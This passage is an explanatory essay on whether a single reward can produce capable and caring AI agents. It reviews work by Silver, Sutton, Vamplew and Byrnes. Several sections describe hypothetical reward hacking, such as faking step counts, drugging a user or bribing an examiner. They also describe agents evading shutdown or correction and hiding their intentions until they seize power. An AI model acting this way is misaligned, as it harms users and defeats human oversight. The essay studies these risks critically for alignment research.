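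This claim is stronger than the reward hypothesis, which is only that a reward can express any goal. For example, a designer who wants correct sentences can reward them directly. The stronger claim implies that the pebble collector would learn to speak without such a reward, because speaking helps it collect pebbles.

The best evidence in the paper comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its reward depended only on the result of each game, yet it learned openings, endgames and how to balance attack and defence. Silver and his co-authors acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

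The third step describes an agent that maximises its reward, but a learning agent may never do so. A pebble collector that settles for the pebbles within reach doesn't need to learn about tides. Even on a grid of 36 squares, the hungry-thirsty agents missed chances to eat because they learned too slowly from fitness alone. *Reward is enough* gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. It does note that an agent can learn from more than its reward, for instance by predicting what it will see next or by watching others. That is plausible, but the agent's skills would then depend on its learning method as well as its reward.

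The skill also has to help the agent earn reward in its environment. The paper's kitchen robot, which maximises cleanliness, benefits from understanding conversation only if what people say helps it predict the next mess. According to a footnote, a person might judge cleanliness by inspecting the kitchen occasionally, so even this simple reward could depend on that person's standard of a clean kitchen.

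### Can one number hold several goals?

A squirrel has to eat, avoid pain and find a mate. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that a single number can't represent such goals properly. The usual way to combine goals is a weighted sum, and some sensible compromises never win under any weights. Suppose a robot can clear a table in three ways, with these invented scores:

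| Plan | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep everything into a crate | 10 | 0 |
| Carry each cup separately | 0 | 10 |
| Use a tray | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight $w$ and care has weight $1 - w$, the tray scores 4 for every $w$. One of the two weights is at least 0.5, so one of the other plans always scores 5 or more. The robot will therefore never use the tray, even if its owner dislikes both waiting and broken cups.

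A designer could solve this by rewarding the lower of the two scores, which is still a single number. The example is therefore a problem only for weighted sums. Vamplew and colleagues give a harder case, in which one goal has absolute priority, so that no gain in speed can make up for a loss of safety. When both quantities vary continuously, no single number can represent this preference. The preference also violates the continuity axiom of Bowling and colleagues.

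Their other evidence comes from animals. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours. Even salt has several signals, including taste and the concentration of the blood. Dopamine, an obvious candidate for a single reward signal in the brain, seems to signal reward prediction error rather than reward. Brain regions that appear to compare values also assign food a higher value when the animal is hungry.

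This is convincing evidence that animals have many drives. It doesn't rule out a single reward number, because that number can depend on several drives, as the winning reward in the hungry-thirsty experiment did.

The practical case for separate rewards is better. An agent that receives one reward for speed and another for care can learn about both and adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change. It can also report which trade-off it made. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. A system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products could recognise that the trade-off is new to it and ask a person to decide, or shut down if it has time. They admit that such oversight might fail with an AI more intelligent than its overseers.

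### Heart rates and exam results

Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an agent's rewards come from the consequences of its actions in the world. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty provides what they call a grounded reward, whereas an expert who approves the recipe before anyone bakes it is giving a prejudgement. Many grounded rewards are measurements that require no opinion, such as a user's resting heart rate, the strength of a new material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

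Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits an agent, because it can't discover strategies that its judges undervalue. Their example of learning beyond human data is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks them. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker is an unusually good source of reward, since a valid proof is what the user wants, and few measurements of health or education are so close to the goal.

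An agent that maximised one measurement would be of little use as a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that users can steer. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs a single number as the reward. That number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks for help with fitness, or be her exam result if she wants to learn Spanish. The network is then adjusted according to how satisfied she is.

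They describe this as optimisation at two levels. The agent learns the policy that earns the most reward under the network's current weights $w$, and the user's feedback changes the weights.

Take a deliberately simple version for fitness, with invented numbers:

$$r_w = w_1 \cdot \text{steps} + w_2 \cdot \text{sleep} + w_3 \cdot \text{heart}$$

Here "steps" is the number of extra steps per day in thousands, "sleep" is extra hours per night, and "heart" is the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute. All three weights start at 1. The assistant compares two plans:

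- Treadmill sessions until midnight bring 6,000 extra steps, cost two hours of sleep and lower the heart rate by 2. The reward is $6 - 2 + 2 = 6$.
- A walk at lunchtime brings 3,000 extra steps, leaves sleep unchanged and also lowers the heart rate by 2. The reward is $3 + 0 + 2 = 5$.

The assistant recommends the treadmill, and after a week the user reports that she is exhausted. The network uses her report to correct the reward function, raising the weight of sleep to 3, so she doesn't have to write any code. The treadmill now scores $6 - 6 + 2 = 2$ and the walk still scores 5, so the assistant switches to the walk.

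This has the same structure as the search that Singh, Lewis and Barto ran, with the user's satisfaction as the fitness function. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that human feedback could be the overall objective, with the grounded reward as an intrinsic reward that serves it. But the earlier search could test each of thousands of candidate rewards over a full lifetime. A user's life can't be rerun for each candidate, and the user will supply only a few ratings, some of them weeks after the advice that led to them. Ten ratings can't determine the weights of 100 measurements without strong assumptions about which measurements matter.

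Some grounded signals also depend on human judgement more than the term "grounded" implies. For example, examiners decide what a Spanish exam tests, so an assistant that maximises the user's score may drill exam phrases and leave the user unable to order lunch in Spanish. Even when a signal is measured in the world, people still have to decide which measurement to use and what counts as a good value.

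Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They hope that feedback would correct a bad reward in time, so that an agent told to make paperclips would change course when people showed concern. They add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment between the agent's goals and what people want.

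### Learning without human data

Silver has since left DeepMind to found a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The company is valued at $5 billion and plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. One of the new cofounders is Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the learned rewards and the discovered learning rule described earlier. Sequoia Capital, an investor, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company uses no pre-training or human data and takes the Era of Experience as its guide.

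Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab. Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his cofounder argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. By the same reasoning, a network that estimates what a user wants would need constant updating.

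An agent that learns without human data still needs something to determine which outcomes earn a reward. In games, the programmed rules do this by deciding who has won. Outside games, there are no such rules, so Silver's company will have to find or build another way to decide which outcomes to reward.

### Competence and concern for people

A reward that makes an agent competent at many things may not make it care about people. *Reward is enough* is about competence. In its examples, the pebble collector would become good at dealing with people in order to recruit them, and the kitchen robot would do so in order to stop their children making a mess.

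*Reward is enough* presents its pebble corporation as a success, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They also criticise the paper for not saying which reward would suit people. They propose giving the agent separate objectives, including safety and ethics, and having people review the trade-offs.

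Silver and Sutton rely on feedback from users. Byrnes agrees that agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably become far more capable than people, but he disagrees that user feedback would reliably make them care about people. He says nobody, himself included, yet has a reward function that would.

### The tracker on the paint shaker

Byrnes (2025) begins his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, by asking how an agent could score highly on each measurement without doing what the user wants. The agent could attach her step tracker to a paint shaker, drug her to increase her sleep duration, or bribe the examiner to improve her Spanish results. If her satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent could force her to say she is satisfied.

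Changing the weights doesn't solve this. Suppose the paint shaker registers 40,000 extra steps a day and changes nothing else. In the fitness example, it scores 40 points and the lunchtime walk scores 5. The walk scores higher only if the weight of steps falls below about 0.054. At a weight of 0.05, the walk scores 2.15 and the shaker scores 2, but 3,000 real steps then add only 0.15 points. A weight low enough to prevent the trick therefore makes exercise count for almost nothing, and the agent can still drug the user. Byrnes calls the set of possible reward functions "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because a clever way of setting 100 weights doesn't help if every choice is bad.

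Developers currently deal with such problems by watching the agent, changing the reward and training again, as Sony's racing team did. Byrnes expects this method to work for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems, but it stops working once an agent can foresee the correction. An agent that plans well would treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to plan around, much as a person packs lunch if the cafeteria might be closed. It might then hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

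He also warns that an agent may seem friendly without being friendly. Today's language models learned to write by imitating people, so he counts their niceness as some evidence that they really are nice. An agent that learns from experience doesn't copy people in this way. If it sees Ahmed join a queue and get ice cream, it may learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives it a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream. Similarly, it can learn that something would hurt Ahmed without caring whether he gets hurt.

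One reply is to limit the agent to short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this would reduce the danger, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Another reply is to describe the goal in words, since language models already interpret such descriptions sensibly. Byrnes answers in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that reward functions are written in code. That code can include a learned model of what people want, as Motif's did, but he expects that agents would still exploit the reward, though in different ways.

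The first part of Byrnes's case is well supported, since Motif's agent exploited a faulty check with its hallucinated oracle. His near-certainty that a powerful agent would only pretend to be kind goes well beyond such evidence, because it depends on reasoning about agents nobody has built. Sutton has made a similar point in a talk, asking why people already worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that Sutton, in his own preprint, reasons about the algorithms of future agents to predict what those agents will be able to do. Applying the same reasoning to their motives is fair, but it can't show how likely the worst outcome is.

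### Drives in the brain

Byrnes thinks that a suitable reward function probably exists, and his programme starts from humans, the one known case in which high intelligence and kindness occur together. He describes the human brain as a reinforcement learning agent with two parts. A large learning system, which includes the cortex, learns how the world works and which plans are promising. A smaller innate system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies evolved rewards, such as those for eating when hungry and avoiding pain. He acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about this picture, partly because they define reinforcement learning differently.

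Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. He asks how these instincts work and whether an AI could have something similar.

Part of his answer is that the brain can reward thoughts. He calls most artificial reward functions "behaviorist" because they depend only on what an agent visibly does. Such a function penalizes a lie only when somebody detects it, so in practice the agent learns not to get caught. A person, however, can feel bad about a lie that nobody will discover. Curiosity is a rare artificial reward that isn't behaviorist, since it depends on errors in the agent's own predictions.

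Byrnes uses the fear of spiders to explain how such a reward might arise. Genes can build a detector that responds to the sight of a big spider, but they can't directly build one for the belief that a spider is hiding nearby. If the reward came only from the first detector, closing your eyes would make you feel better. He proposes that the brain also trains a predictor, which learns to recognize related thoughts and triggers the bad feeling even when the spider is out of sight.

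Compassion could work similarly. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and a predictor learns from them what it is like to be with another person. It then responds even to the thought of someone suffering, such as a friend in another country. Byrnes suggests that the predictor learns only when people are present. Otherwise, it would gradually learn that harm to absent people has no unpleasant consequences.

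Byrnes tests the idea by imagining that a supernatural being offers to give your spouse a bubble tea if you press a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody will ever know. Most people would refuse because the thought of the aliens dying is unpleasant in itself. An agent whose reward depended only on visible events would have no such reason to refuse.

A second drive rewards people for the approval of others, including approval they only imagine. Byrnes thinks this is where pride comes from. People can take pride in how they act as well as in the result. This matters for AI safety because an agent that only wanted people to end up in control could seize power now and return it much later, while one that wanted people to remain in control throughout would have to reject that plan.

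### What human kindness can prove

Many other mammals form social bonds, but only humans can also invent technologies and run large projects. The evidence that a very capable agent can also be kind therefore comes from a single species. It shows that the combination is possible in a human brain with a human life, but not that engineers could reproduce it in a machine with no body, no childhood and no need for help from others.

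The mechanism is also unknown. Byrnes calls his account of compassion a sketch and says it needs much more experimental work. If the predictor works differently, an AI built on the sketch might lack whatever makes human compassion stable.

Upbringing matters as well. Children spend years with adults who care for them, correct them and teach them whom to respect, and no one has tested a human reward function outside some kind of human society. Byrnes's partial answer is that attempts to teach empathy to people who lack the usual social drives have tended to make them better at faking it. This suggests that upbringing can't replace the innate drives, but it doesn't show that the drives would be enough on their own. He accepts that a solution would have to specify the training environment along with the reward function.

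People with ordinary social instincts can also be ruthless towards outsiders. Byrnes describes how Europeans killed and enslaved Native Americans, including some who had helped them. He uses this as a warning about powerful AI, but the Europeans presumably had the same instincts he hopes to learn from. His more hopeful example is that working-age adults keep their pets and look after their frail parents, although they could take everything they own. An AI would need to treat all of humanity with similar care, and we can't be sure from human history that a copy of our drives would make it do so.

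### Fitting the reward too closely

Even a reward function copied from the brain might fail under heavy optimisation, as reward models do. The better an agent's desires match the reward, the more it will want to exploit any errors in the reward. This objection applies to compassion too, since an agent rewarded for signs of human happiness might prefer to produce the signs directly.

Byrnes accepts the problem, which he calls "over-sculpting". His partial answer is that training could stop adjusting the agent's desires before they match the reward too closely. DeepSeek did something comparable when it used its reward models only near the end of training. Byrnes thinks stopping all this learning at a fixed time would be too crude, and prefers to pause it only in certain situations. He believes the brain does this for compassion, pausing the learning when nobody else is present.

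People's desires often differ from their innate rewards. Someone may refuse an addictive drug because she doesn't want to become addicted, although her brain would reward her for taking it. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the reward. This is sensible from their point of view, but a programmer would be alarmed to find an agent similarly editing its own reward function.

Pausing the learning also creates problems, because the agent's desires would depend on what it happened to experience before the pause, and it would have to extend them to situations its training never covered. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution.

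The strength of each drive would also need adjusting. In a discussion below the essay, Byrnes notes that almost any human drive causes serious psychological problems when it is extremely strong or weak, and he sees no way to find the right strengths without experiments. Their results could be misleading, because the test environment will differ from the real world. For example, an AI might turn out to feel compassion for other AIs but not for people.
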